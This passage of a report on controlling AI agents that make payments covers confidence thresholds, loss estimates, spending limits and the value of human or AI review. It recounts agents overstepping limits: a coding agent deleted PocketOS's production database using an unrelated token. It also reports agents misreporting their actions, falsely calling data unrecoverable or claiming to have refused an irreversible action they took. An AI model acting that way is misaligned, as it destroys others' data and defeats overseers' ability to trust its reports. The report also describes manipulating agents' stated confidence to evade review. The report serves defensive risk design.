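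A small set of labelled questions provides most of the benefit of rescaling. For one model at a 75% threshold, the unscaled probabilities scored −0.89, where refusing everything scores 0. Rescaling with 100 labelled questions raised the score to −0.04, 200 raised it to +0.02, and 2,540 raised it only to +0.04. The stricter thresholds that large payments require would need far more labelled questions, for the reasons given earlier.

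In the shop, the agent might propose a $300 refund with 99% confidence. The software could then check 400 audited refunds with the same stated confidence and find that 380, or 95%, were right. The expected loss would be $15 instead of the $3 implied by the agent's stated confidence. That is more than the $10 cost of a review, so the software would escalate the refund.

This arrangement also fails more safely than using the agent's stated confidence directly. If that confidence doesn't help tell correct payments from wrong ones, rescaling gives every payment of a given type nearly the same probability of error, and the expected-loss rule becomes a limit on the payment amount, based on the agent's track record.

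### What happens when confidence earns permission

In the results so far, stating high confidence did not give the models more freedom to act. If it lets an agent skip review, training could push the agent to state higher confidence, just as paying loan officers by volume raised the ratings they gave. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that ordinary training already favours overconfidence. Four widely used benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, so a guess never scores worse than declining, and a common training method rewards models in the same way.

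Moon compared models before and after the stage of training that teaches them which answers people prefer. Their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while their accuracy barely changed. Their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, so rescaling it could undo most of the increase. This gives some support to the idea that training an agent would inflate its stated confidence if that confidence decided what it could do alone. The idea remains a prediction, because none of the studies here trained such an agent. Rewarding accurate forecasts, as Hathidara did, counteracts such inflation.

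The shop could inflate the agent's stated confidence without any training, by changing how it asks for it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording the request without changing its meaning can shift the score enough to alter a decision, even when the answer stays the same. If a shop tries ten wordings and keeps the one that causes the fewest escalations, it is probably choosing the one that makes the agent most overconfident. It should instead compare the error rates among the payments each wording would let through.

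A confidence threshold also selects for overestimates. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 easy refunds, of which it gets 99% right, and 1,000 difficult ones, of which it gets 90% right. It states 99% confidence for all the easy refunds and, by chance, for 100 of the difficult ones. If the shop lets it act alone whenever it states 99% confidence, it will pay 1,100 refunds and get about 20 wrong. This error rate of 1.8% is nearly double the 1% you would expect from the threshold.

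Outsiders can deliberately change an agent's stated confidence. *Nudgeability* (2026) exposed models to confident or doubtful language and measured how often they passed a problem on instead of answering it. Doubtful language led to more delegation in all 18 combinations of open model and task, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For some larger models, the difference exceeded 60 points. Whether a model changed its decision on a problem had little to do with whether it could solve that problem alone. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that attacks can also severely distort stated confidence.

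Neither study involved payments, but a customer's confident tone could raise the agent's confidence even if the message contains no hidden instructions. A shop can test for this by adding a line like "your colleague has already confirmed this" to old refund requests and checking whether the agent's confidence rises. Outside software that rescales the model's probability doesn't remove this risk, because it still starts from that probability and its rescaling is based on mostly honest requests. The shop still needs a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

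## Can the loss be estimated before the agent acts?

So far, the payment amount has mostly served as an estimate of the loss a mistake would cause. This is a reasonable start for a refund, but the shop may get some of its money back, and some of the most damaging actions move no money.

### How banks turn an amount into a loss

A bank rarely loses the whole of a bad loan, so it estimates the expected loss from three figures:

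expected loss = probability of default × exposure at default × loss given default.

Exposure at default is what the borrower owes on the day it stops paying. Loss given default is the share of that debt the bank loses, including the cost of collecting the rest.

Suppose a bakery has a $100,000 credit line and has drawn $60,000 of it. Businesses in trouble tend to borrow more, so the bank assumes the bakery would owe $80,000 by the time it defaulted. The bank could sell the ovens for $52,000, less $4,000 in selling costs, and so recover $48,000, or 60% of the debt. The loss given default is therefore 40%, or $32,000. With a 2% chance of default, the expected loss is $640.

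The shop can treat a payment the same way. If its agent pays $450 by card to a seller who never delivers, the shop can dispute the payment and may get the money back. Once a blockchain transfer has settled, no bank or card company can reverse it, so the shop depends on the seller to return the money. The recovery rates in this table are made up.

| | Card payment | Settled blockchain transfer |
|---|---|---|
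| Amount | $450 | $450 |
| Average share recovered after a mistake | 70% | 5% |
| Loss if wrong | $135 | $427.50 |
| Confidence needed to skip a $10 review | 92.6% | 97.7% |

A $500 limit lets both payments through, although a mistake on the second costs three times as much.

Recovery rates are estimates too, and they can fall just when losses are most frequent. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents that could recover, on average, 75% of a purchase's value. To be cautious, the software counted 52% of each purchase as lost instead of 25%, so a $15,000 purchase used $7,800 of the company's loss limit. But when a shock cut average recovery to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the software's running total stayed within it.

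Overestimating the loss is safer than underestimating it. When the software counted half the proper share of each purchase, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs without any warning. When the software counted four times the proper share, only 5% of the proposed spending went through, which somebody would notice quickly.

The shop can also raise the recovery rate by delaying settlement. Mao and colleagues describe a protocol that holds the payment in escrow until an "evaluator" agent has checked the delivery. That moves the risk to the evaluator, because an attacker who compromises it can release the money. A delay without a check helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the payment settles.

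### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent (the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) hit a mismatch in login credentials during a routine task in a test environment. The founder described what followed in a public statement (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live customer database, along with the backups stored on the same volume.

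Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited unrequested destructive commands. Its technical permissions were much wider. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own version of events, Abdelwahab writes that the provider did offer narrower tokens but its website didn't make the choice obvious. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on the website, whereas the agent's command took effect immediately.

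The command contained no amount, so a spending limit would have had nothing to check. The loss was also hard to estimate afterwards. The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. PocketOS had seemed to have lost three months of records, but the loss turned out to be some days of disruption.

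Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions by command as well. The same mistake would cause a much smaller loss today if someone noticed it within two days.

An agent can be wrong about what is recoverable. In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit erased live records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent wrote that a rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked, according to UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build*. Backups can also fail. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described a Swedish production whose backup system failed, so the team had to recut a whole season from raw footage. (The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" and not AI.) A company should test restoring its data before it relies on a backup to estimate the loss.

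### Giving unpriced actions a value

The shop can assign a loss to each type of action that has no price. It might assign $50 to a wrong delivery address, $5,000 to a change to a supplier's bank details and $200,000 to deleting the customer database.

These guesses can be rough and still give the right decision. With the 98% accuracy and $10 review used earlier, the limit is $500, so the deletion needs review whether it would cost $20,000 or $2 million. The guesses need to be more accurate for a cumulative limit, where the assigned values add up, and for an agent that states extreme confidence. At 99.999% confidence, a $200,000 deletion has an expected loss of $2 and would go ahead without review.

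Another approach is to sort actions by how fully they can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes, with a rule for each. The shop examples were added for this report.

| Class | Example in the shop | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Look up an order | Act alone |
| Restorable | Edit a private draft with a saved copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable at a known, limited cost | Order stock that the supplier takes back for a $20 fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
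| Hard to recover | Change who can log in to the payment system | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Send the customer list to an outsider | Never act alone |

An action counts as restorable only if someone has saved the earlier state in full, the agent's owner can put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A deleted public message fails the last condition even if the shop has a copy.

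The classes are hard to apply. Sufi, one of the scheme's designers, rated 148 agent tools with the help of AI suggestions and agreed with the project's draft class for only 75. Sufi gave 67 of the others a more severe class and 6 a milder one. This wasn't an independent check, but if a designer of the scheme disagrees with its draft about half the time, dollar values for the same actions would probably vary at least as much.

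An action can also become harder to undo as time passes. In tests with text files, a colleague had done later work in eight cases, and restoring the saved copy erased it in all eight. Software that first checked for later changes avoided this, but in some cases it could only stop and leave the problem to a person.

### Plain approval for irreversible actions

For irreversible actions, the shop can skip the estimate and always require approval. UT Austin's lecture recommends two approvers for deletions. It also recommends that each approval cover one exact action, expire quickly, and be checked again just before the software carries out the action. If a manager approves deleting 200 test records and the list then grows to 20,000, the approval no longer applies.

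The requirement has to be built into software that the agent can't bypass, since PocketOS's written rule didn't stop the deletion. The agent's own reports are no substitute, because *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents decline to act, found cases in which agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

The drawback is frequent interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied a rule requiring approval for anything in the last three classes to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, made with the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents would have had to ask for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 successful runs, only 119 would have needed no approval.

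The full rule would have asked before the harmful action in all 29 attacks where the researchers could identify such an action, though in 11 of these it would have asked only because it treated web visits as a way for data to leak. A narrower rule covering only high-severity actions would have cut the requests in ordinary runs to 1,087, but it would have asked before the harmful action in only 9 of the 29 attacks.

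### Small payments that add up

Forty payments of $450 each stay under a $500 per-payment limit but cost $18,000 in total. A fraudster might arrange this deliberately, but a software loop can have the same effect. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases of agent systems overrunning their budgets and traces many overruns to faults such as repeating a tool call until it succeeds. Because the catalogue collects only overruns, it can't show how common they are.

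In an extreme case from August 2012, which involved no language model, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. These produced more than 4 million trades, averaging about 100 shares each, and the firm lost over $460 million. The account that received the trades had a limit on its total position, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to an automatic control, according to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. The SEC, the American markets regulator, found that Knight's risk controls couldn't stop orders that together exceeded the firm's thresholds.

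A cumulative limit of $2,000 a day would stop the forty payments after the fourth. In Mohammadi's simulation, however, attackers who spread their transfers over three periods got 72% of the money through because the limit reset each period. The shop could add a monthly limit, which would catch the slower attack but could also block honest customers for longer.

A limit per counterparty, such as $500 a month for each customer, blocks the forty payments without holding up anyone else. But a fraudster can get around it by opening forty accounts. Overlapping rules can also defeat it. Under *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, a payment goes through if any one of the agent's active policies allows it. An agent with a $500 policy for daily purchases and a $5,000 policy for emergencies could make an ordinary $3,000 purchase, unless the emergency policy has conditions that exclude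 it.

### How American banks stop borrowers from splitting loans

Bank regulators face the same problem when one borrower applies under several names. *Lending Limits*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a national bank to lend one borrower up to 15% of the bank's capital and surplus, roughly the bank's own funds plus its reserves for bad loans. The bank may lend another 10% if easily sold collateral fully covers the extra amount.

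A bank with $100 million in capital and surplus has a basic limit of $15 million. Suppose a property developer who wants $24 million sets up three companies, and each applies for $8 million. The bank must still add the loans together if they meet either of two tests.

The direct benefit test depends on who ends up with the loan money. If the three companies pass their loans on to the developer, the full $24 million counts as lending to the developer. Genuine arm's-length purchases are exempt, so if a company uses its loan to buy land from an unrelated seller, the loan doesn't count as lending to the seller.

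The common enterprise test depends mainly on how the borrowers will repay. It combines the loans if all three companies expect to repay from the same source, such as the sale of one housing estate, and none has other income that could fully repay its debts. It also combines loans to companies under common control if one gets at least half of its annual receipts from another or makes at least half of its payments to it. Loans are also combined when people borrow separately to buy the same business, or when the regulator finds from the facts that a common enterprise exists.

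Under these tests, the developer gains nothing by setting up more companies, because the limit applies to whoever ends up with the money or has to produce the repayment. But the bank has to find the connections between borrowers. The worksheet for lenders in *Avoiding Lending Limit Problems* (Guard) starts with who owns the borrower and who will receive the proceeds, though a borrower who lies about ownership could still get past it. If two borrowers merge after the bank has lent to both, the rule doesn't treat the earlier loans as a violation, but the bank must make reasonable efforts to get back within the limit.

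A shop could add up all refunds that go to the same bank account, even if forty customers requested them. It could do the same for customer accounts that share a device or delivery address. Flatmates also share addresses, so such a match should lead to a review, not a refusal. A fraudster with forty stolen identities and forty bank accounts would escape both checks.

How software classifies the payments also matters. Mohammadi simulated attackers who split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass each agent's limit. All of it went through when the agents had separate limits, but $459,000 went through when they shared one, however finely the attackers split the transfer. When the attackers could label their transfers as refundable, $1 million got through, so the label has to come from software that the agent doesn't control.

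### One fault in a thousand agents

If a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each with a $500 limit, a single fault shared by all of them can put $500,000 at risk. The expected loss doesn't reflect this exposure. If each copy makes one $500 payment, with a 1% chance of an error that loses the full amount, the total expected loss is $5,000.

| | Errors are independent | All copies share one fault |
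|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per payment | $5 | $5 |
| Expected total loss | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of losing nothing | Almost zero | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than $10,000 | Less than 1% | 1%, and the loss is then $500,000 |

With a $10 review, the expected-loss rule lets every payment through in both cases.

Copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to resemble the second column. Mohammadi also examined recorded runs in which agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the runs exposed to an instruction contained the same external action, such as a payment or an e-mail. Using models from several vendors may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some questions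 may have leaked into the training data, and forecasting differs from checking invoices, so the correlation for payments could be lower.

A spending limit shared by all the agents can keep their combined purchases from exceeding the loss a company will tolerate. In Mohammadi's simulation, each of the 50 agents could spend up to $50,000 per purchase, and the company would tolerate a loss of $250,000 a day. A jump in a supplier's price prompted all of them to buy. With separate limits, exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerated loss, or about $600,000, and with 1,000 agents it reached 48 times, or $12 million. A shared limit that software checked before every purchase kept the company within its tolerance in all 300 runs.

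However, the shared limit let through only 14% of the purchases during the rush, and ordinary purchases afterwards had to wait for the next reset. An attacker could use up the allowance to stop the company from buying anything. Halting the agents only after losses appeared worked less well. When the loss information arrived 50 time steps late, a delay as long as the rush itself, exposure was 2.2 times the tolerated loss.

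No company can set a shared limit for agents that belong to others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon raised a similar concern, saying that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further up the supply chain (Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*).

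### Harm the shop doesn't pay for

A shop that estimates only its own losses will review too little. Suppose a mistake costs the shop $50 and a customer $600, and the agent makes it 3% of the time. The shop's expected loss is $1.50, so it skips the $10 review. The combined expected loss is $19.50, so the review would be worth its cost. In the PocketOS case, the rental firms and their customers bore much of the disruption, although they had no say in what the agent could do.

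Liability can move such losses back to the company that caused them. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled, as reported in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. But the company pays only if people notice the harm, make a claim and win. If one in ten customers does, the shop's average cost per mistake rises from $50 to $110, and its expected loss is $3.30, still too low to justify a review. The shop could use the full $650 in the rule anyway, but it would be paying for reviews that mostly benefit other people, so it may do this only if a law or contract requires it.

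Some harms are hard to express in dollars. If the agent gives a customer's address to a violent former partner, any dollar figure for the harm would be arbitrary, whether $10,000 or $1 million. A single dollar budget would also let savings on refunds offset a leak of personal data. Mohammadi suggests keeping separate accounts where money, lost data, interrupted service and legal exposure have no common unit. The shop could then let the agent refund up to $2,000 a day but require approval before it discloses any address.

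Separate accounts don't remove the comparison entirely. If a reviewer has time for only one more case today, the shop still has to decide whether a $5,000 invoice matters more than a request for a customer's address. It can avoid putting a price on the address request by always reviewing such requests first, but the invoice may then go unpaid or unchecked.

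## Does review above the limit reduce losses?

Escalating a $5,000 invoice protects the shop only if the reviewer stops payments the agent would have got wrong. Under the escalation formula given earlier, a $10 reviewer who misses half the errors is worth no more than a perfect one who charges $20. In practice, risk managers at one bank prevented more than half of defaults, while people approving a coding agent's commands caught about one dangerous command in seven.

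### Risk managers at a mortgage bank

The best evidence that review can work comes from 76,372 mortgage applications at a large European bank. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) compared loans that needed a risk manager's approval with similar loans that a loan officer could approve alone. The bank's review rule depended on risk, not loan size. Software rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and calculated the loan as a share of the home's value. The bank rejected anyone rated 9 or worse and tightened the review rule for everyone else in May 2009.

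| Loan as a share of the home's value | Needed review before May 2009 | Needed review from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 72% | None | None |
| 72–90% | None | Rating 8 |
| 90–100% | None | Ratings 6 to 8 |
| Over 100% | All | All |

Berg could therefore compare the same kinds of loan before and after review became compulsory. Among loans that newly required review, the odds of default within two years fell by almost 60% relative to other loans. The drop came suddenly in May 2009, so a gradual economic recovery is unlikely to explain it.

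Berg also compared loans on either side of the new line. Among loans for 90–100% of the home's value, an officer could approve those rated 5 without review, and 4.36% of them defaulted. Loans rated 6 should have been riskier, but they needed review and only 2.54% defaulted. Before May 2009 there was no such drop. After allowing for the usual rise in defaults as ratings worsen, Berg estimates that review cut the default rate by about 2.8 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds. Some officers changed their entries to avoid review, but the bank had kept the first entries. An estimate using those was only slightly smaller (2.9 points, against 3.3 by the same method without the correction).

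The risk managers did this without speaking to any borrowers. They all worked in one city, read the electronic file, and phoned or e-mailed the loan officer with questions. In one case, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishment. The file included no budget for the work, and the applicants could not have paid for it from their income, so the risk manager refused.

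The bank paid loan officers by volume, which gave them a reason to overlook the state of the house. Risk managers earned a fixed salary, and the bank blamed them if too many loans defaulted. Berg attributes the result to these opposing incentives. Review helped about as much with experienced loan officers as with new ones, which suggests that risk managers did more than correct beginners' mistakes.

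Review also turned away many people who would have repaid. In Berg's rough calculation, review halves the default rate and stops a third of the loans. If 5% of all these loans would have defaulted without review, and 2.5% of the approved ones still do, then 10% of the stopped loans would have defaulted and 90% would have been sound. The bank may accept that, since it earned a margin of only about 1% a year on each loan and one default can wipe out the profit on many good ones. A shop that refused nine honest $400 refunds to stop one false claim would be treating its customers terribly. Its reviewers need to find out which claims are false, rather than just refuse more of them.

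### What a distant reviewer doesn't use

Reviewers can make worse decisions if they ignore what the person below them has learned. Liberti and Mian (*Estimating The Effect Of Hierarchies On Information Use*, 2006) examined 424 companies that applied for credit from a multinational bank in Argentina. For each company, the loan officer collected objective figures, such as the return on assets, and gave subjective grades, such as an A for professionalism. When someone above the loan officer decided, the size of the loan depended more on the figures and less on the grades.

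The bank had up to five approval levels, and the weight given to the grades fell at the first level outside the loan officer's branch rather than steadily from one level to the next. That first outside level was the third for some loans and the fourth for others. The fall was smaller if the loan officer was experienced. Liberti and Mian suggest that senior staff learn through repeated contact what a particular officer means by an A.

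Giving the grades less weight could be sensible if officers inflate them, as officers did at the Swiss banks described earlier. Berg's risk managers reduced defaults even though they reviewed loans from a distance. Mortgages may suit distant review better than company loans, because payslips and appraisals lose little when sent by e-mail. Each branch also always dealt with the same risk manager, who could learn how far to trust each officer. A shop could copy this by having one person review all invoices of a certain kind, so that they learn which of the agent's warnings tend to be right.

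Bouwens and Kroos (2019) found a less favourable result in *The Effect of Delegation of Decision Rights and Control*, a study of a bank's loans to small firms. Loans that needed approval from a higher level carried larger discounts on the standard interest rate, and the bank was more likely to downgrade their quality soon afterwards. The bank's loan officers had an incentive to make loans regardless of who approved them, so they may have described borrowers too favourably to their superiors.

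This is weaker evidence than Berg's because the bank sent its larger and riskier loans up for approval, and those might have deteriorated more often anyway. The discounts are harder to explain that way, since a riskier borrower should normally pay more. They suggest that some approvers accepted an overly optimistic account.

### Reviewers who run out of time

In *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured review times from the records of 145,982 loan applications that 92 officers reviewed at the headquarters of a large Chinese bank. An application could include hundreds of pages of supporting documents. The median review took 18 minutes, and the median officer handled 19 applications a day.

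The front page of each application showed whether the applicant was a local resident and whether they worked for the state. Huang and colleagues used these facts to classify applicants as having higher or lower social status. They compared the tenth of cases handled when officers were least busy with the tenth handled when officers were busiest. Because an officer might work fast to go home early, the researchers also measured workload by the number of applications that software had assigned, which officers couldn't control.

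| Change from least to most busy | Lower-status applicants | Higher-status applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Review time, by applications handled | −53% | −38% |
| Review time, by applications assigned | −23% | −10% |
| Approval rate, by applications handled | −8 points | −2 points (could be chance) |
| Approval rate, by applications assigned | −4 points | +5 points |

Busy officers relied more on the front page. The reasons they gave for rejections suggest that they also made fewer extra checks on lower-status applicants, according to an appendix to *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*.

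The researchers explain this with a simple model. Reading an application takes effort, so an officer reads it only if it might change the decision. The officer rejects applications unread if applicants of that type are usually bad, and approves them unread if applicants of that type are nearly always good. Busier officers decide more applications this way. This bank rejected two-thirds of applications, so most of the hasty decisions were probably rejections. In a shop where 98% of the agent's proposed payments are right, a hurried reviewer would approve nearly everything.

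Huang and colleagues couldn't see which borrowers defaulted, so their study doesn't show what the haste cost the bank. *Making sense of soft information* (2018) partly fills that gap with records from a credit union. Relying on soft information (impressions that are hard to put into numbers) led to worse loans when officers were busy, and also before weekends and around national holidays.

### Whether a person should have the last word

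Escalating a case from software to a person assumes that the person will judge it better. A large American car lender ran an experiment that puts this in doubt. Starting in 2013, it randomly assigned each loan application either to human underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms, or to an automated system. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) analysed about 2 million applications, which led to some 140,000 loans.

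The automated system's loans were 2.7 percentage points (10.2%) more profitable, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower. The system also charged interest rates that were 0.44 percentage points higher on average, which accounts for some of the extra profit.

The gap was widest where the human underwriters had a reason to work around the rules. Loans above 125% of the car's value needed an exception and a higher interest rate. Underwriters competed with other lenders for each loan, so they had an incentive to offer risky borrowers a good price just below 125%. Three years later, the default rate on loans just below that limit was 8 percentage points lower for the automated system than for the human underwriters.

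The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that human underwriters did about as well as software on simple, low-risk loans. They did worse than the software on risky and complex loans, which are the cases an escalation rule would send to them.

The experiment compared people with software but never had people check the software's decisions, so the two together might have done better than either alone. The car lender's underwriters wanted to win loans, whereas Berg's risk managers had strong reasons to refuse bad ones. The automated system was also built for this one task and could learn from far more past loans than a shop has forged invoices. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a general-purpose agent should overrule its reviewer.

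People may still be better at finding information that is not in the file. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* reports that a machine learning model substantially outperformed loan officers at using figures. But the officers used striking figures, such as a large jump in cash flow, to decide where to ask more questions, and people are better than machines at gathering information that way. In the shop, software could flag suppliers whose bank details have changed, and the reviewer could phone them.

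### People who approve a coding agent's requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these rates alone don't show that users are careless.

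An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives a better idea of how carefully people review permission requests. Each tester worked on a coding task with the agent. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, though approving it never ran anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests.

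An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six that the check had let through, so adding them as a second layer would have raised the share of commands blocked by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, and people might take more care with their own files or money. But the effect is large, and a shop's staff may not care much more about the shop's money than the testers did about the test environment. A $10 review that caught 13.6% of errors would be worthwhile only for payments with an expected loss above about $74.

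People were more critical when they had something larger to judge. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that users were reading the plans. A shop's reviewers might therefore do a better job if they are asked once about a complete refund, with the order and the customer's claim attached, than if they are asked about each step separately.

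People may also turn off an agent's questions if it asks too often. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about certain kinds of commands. About a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

The automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

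Anthropic gives the check the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to win approval. The check performed worse on the test cases when Anthropic restored the explanations and the results of earlier actions. This somewhat supports the earlier suggestion that reviewers should see the original request instead of the agent's summary. Anthropic doesn't recommend the check as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, but its experiment suggests that careful review is rare when reviewers get dozens of requests.

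### An AI manager above an AI shopkeeper

A shop could also use a second agent as the reviewer, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had an AI agent run small shops in Anthropic's offices. In the first phase, the agent lost money and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. In the second, Anthropic added another agent as chief executive, which had to approve all financial decisions.

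The manager denied more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the whole sale price, while a discount may give up only part of it. The number of discounts alone would therefore have made the manager look successful. The shop started to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have been despite the manager.

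The two agents were copies of the same model and tended to make the same mistakes. When an employee asked to lock in a price for onions to be delivered in January, both agents were ready to agree. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The contract was worth about $260, so a $500 limit would have let it through too.

Requiring the shopkeeper agent to follow a procedure worked better than relying on the manager. The agent had to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them, which raised its prices and made its delivery dates more realistic. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions during the same period, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed.

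### When a lower limit raises losses

A shop owner might respond to a costly mistake by lowering the agent's limit. The reviewer then has more payments to check and less time for each.

Suppose the shop has grown, and one reviewer has 360 minutes a day to review escalated payments. The agent gets 2% of payments wrong, whatever their size, and each mistake loses the full amount.

| Size of payment | Payments a day | Average size | Expected loss a day without review |
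|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1,000 | 20 | $3,000 | $1,200 |
| $200 to $1,000 | 40 | $500 | $400 |
| $50 to $200 | 120 | $100 | $240 |

Suppose also that a reviewer who spends t minutes on a payment has a t/(t + 6) chance of catching an error in it. The chance is 75% with 18 minutes, 50% with six and 25% with two. If the reviewer divides the day equally among all escalated payments, the results are as follows.

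| Amount limit | Payments escalated | Minutes for each | Errors caught | Loss prevented | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 18 | 75% | $900 | $940 |
| $200 | 60 | 6 | 50% | $800 | $1,040 |
| $50 | 180 | 2 | 25% | $460 | $1,380 |

Lowering the limit from $1,000 to $50 raises the daily loss by $440, or almost half. The reviewer now looks at every payment in the table but misses most of the errors in the large ones.

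To see when this happens in general, let E be the expected loss on the payments the reviewer already sees, and A the expected loss on those that a lower limit would add. If the share of errors caught falls from d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>2</sub>, the loss prevented goes from d<sub>1</sub>E to d<sub>2</sub>(E + A). Total losses therefore rise when

A/E < d<sub>1</sub>/d<sub>2</sub> − 1.

Lowering the limit from $1,000 to $200 adds $400 (A) to the $1,200 (E), so A/E is 0.33. The right-hand side is 0.75/0.50 − 1, or 0.5, which is larger than A/E, so losses rise. If the agent got more than 3% of the medium-sized payments wrong, A would be above $600 and the lower limit would reduce losses.

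The shop can also avoid the problem by dividing the reviewer's time differently. With a $200 limit, the reviewer could spend 14 minutes on each payment above $1,000 and two minutes on each of the others. This still takes 360 minutes and prevents $940 in losses, slightly more than the $900 prevented with the $1,000 limit. But the reviewer would have to keep to that plan with 40 smaller payments waiting.

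A second reviewer would change the best limit from $1,000 to $200. With 720 minutes of review a day, the remaining loss would be about $773 with the $200 limit and $811 with the $1,000 limit, if the reviewers again divided their time equally. Compared with one reviewer and a $1,000 limit, adding the second reviewer would save at most $167 a day, which may not cover their wages.

The formula for errors caught is invented, and a real reviewer's performance might fall faster or slower. In the table, the share of errors caught falls by a factor of three as the number of cases rises from 20 to 180. In the Claude Code experiment, it fell slightly more within a session, though probably because of repetition rather than a shortage of time.

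A shop can test its own reviewer much as that experiment did. It could add 50 invoices with known faults to the queue over a few months and have software cancel any that the reviewer approves. If the reviewer catches 30, the true detection rate is probably between 45% and 75%. The shop can plant some on quiet days and others on busy ones to see how much a long queue affects detection. If the effect is large, the shop could hold less urgent payments until the next morning. Raising the limit whenever the queue gets long would be riskier, because a fraudster could flood the queue with small claims and then send a large one.
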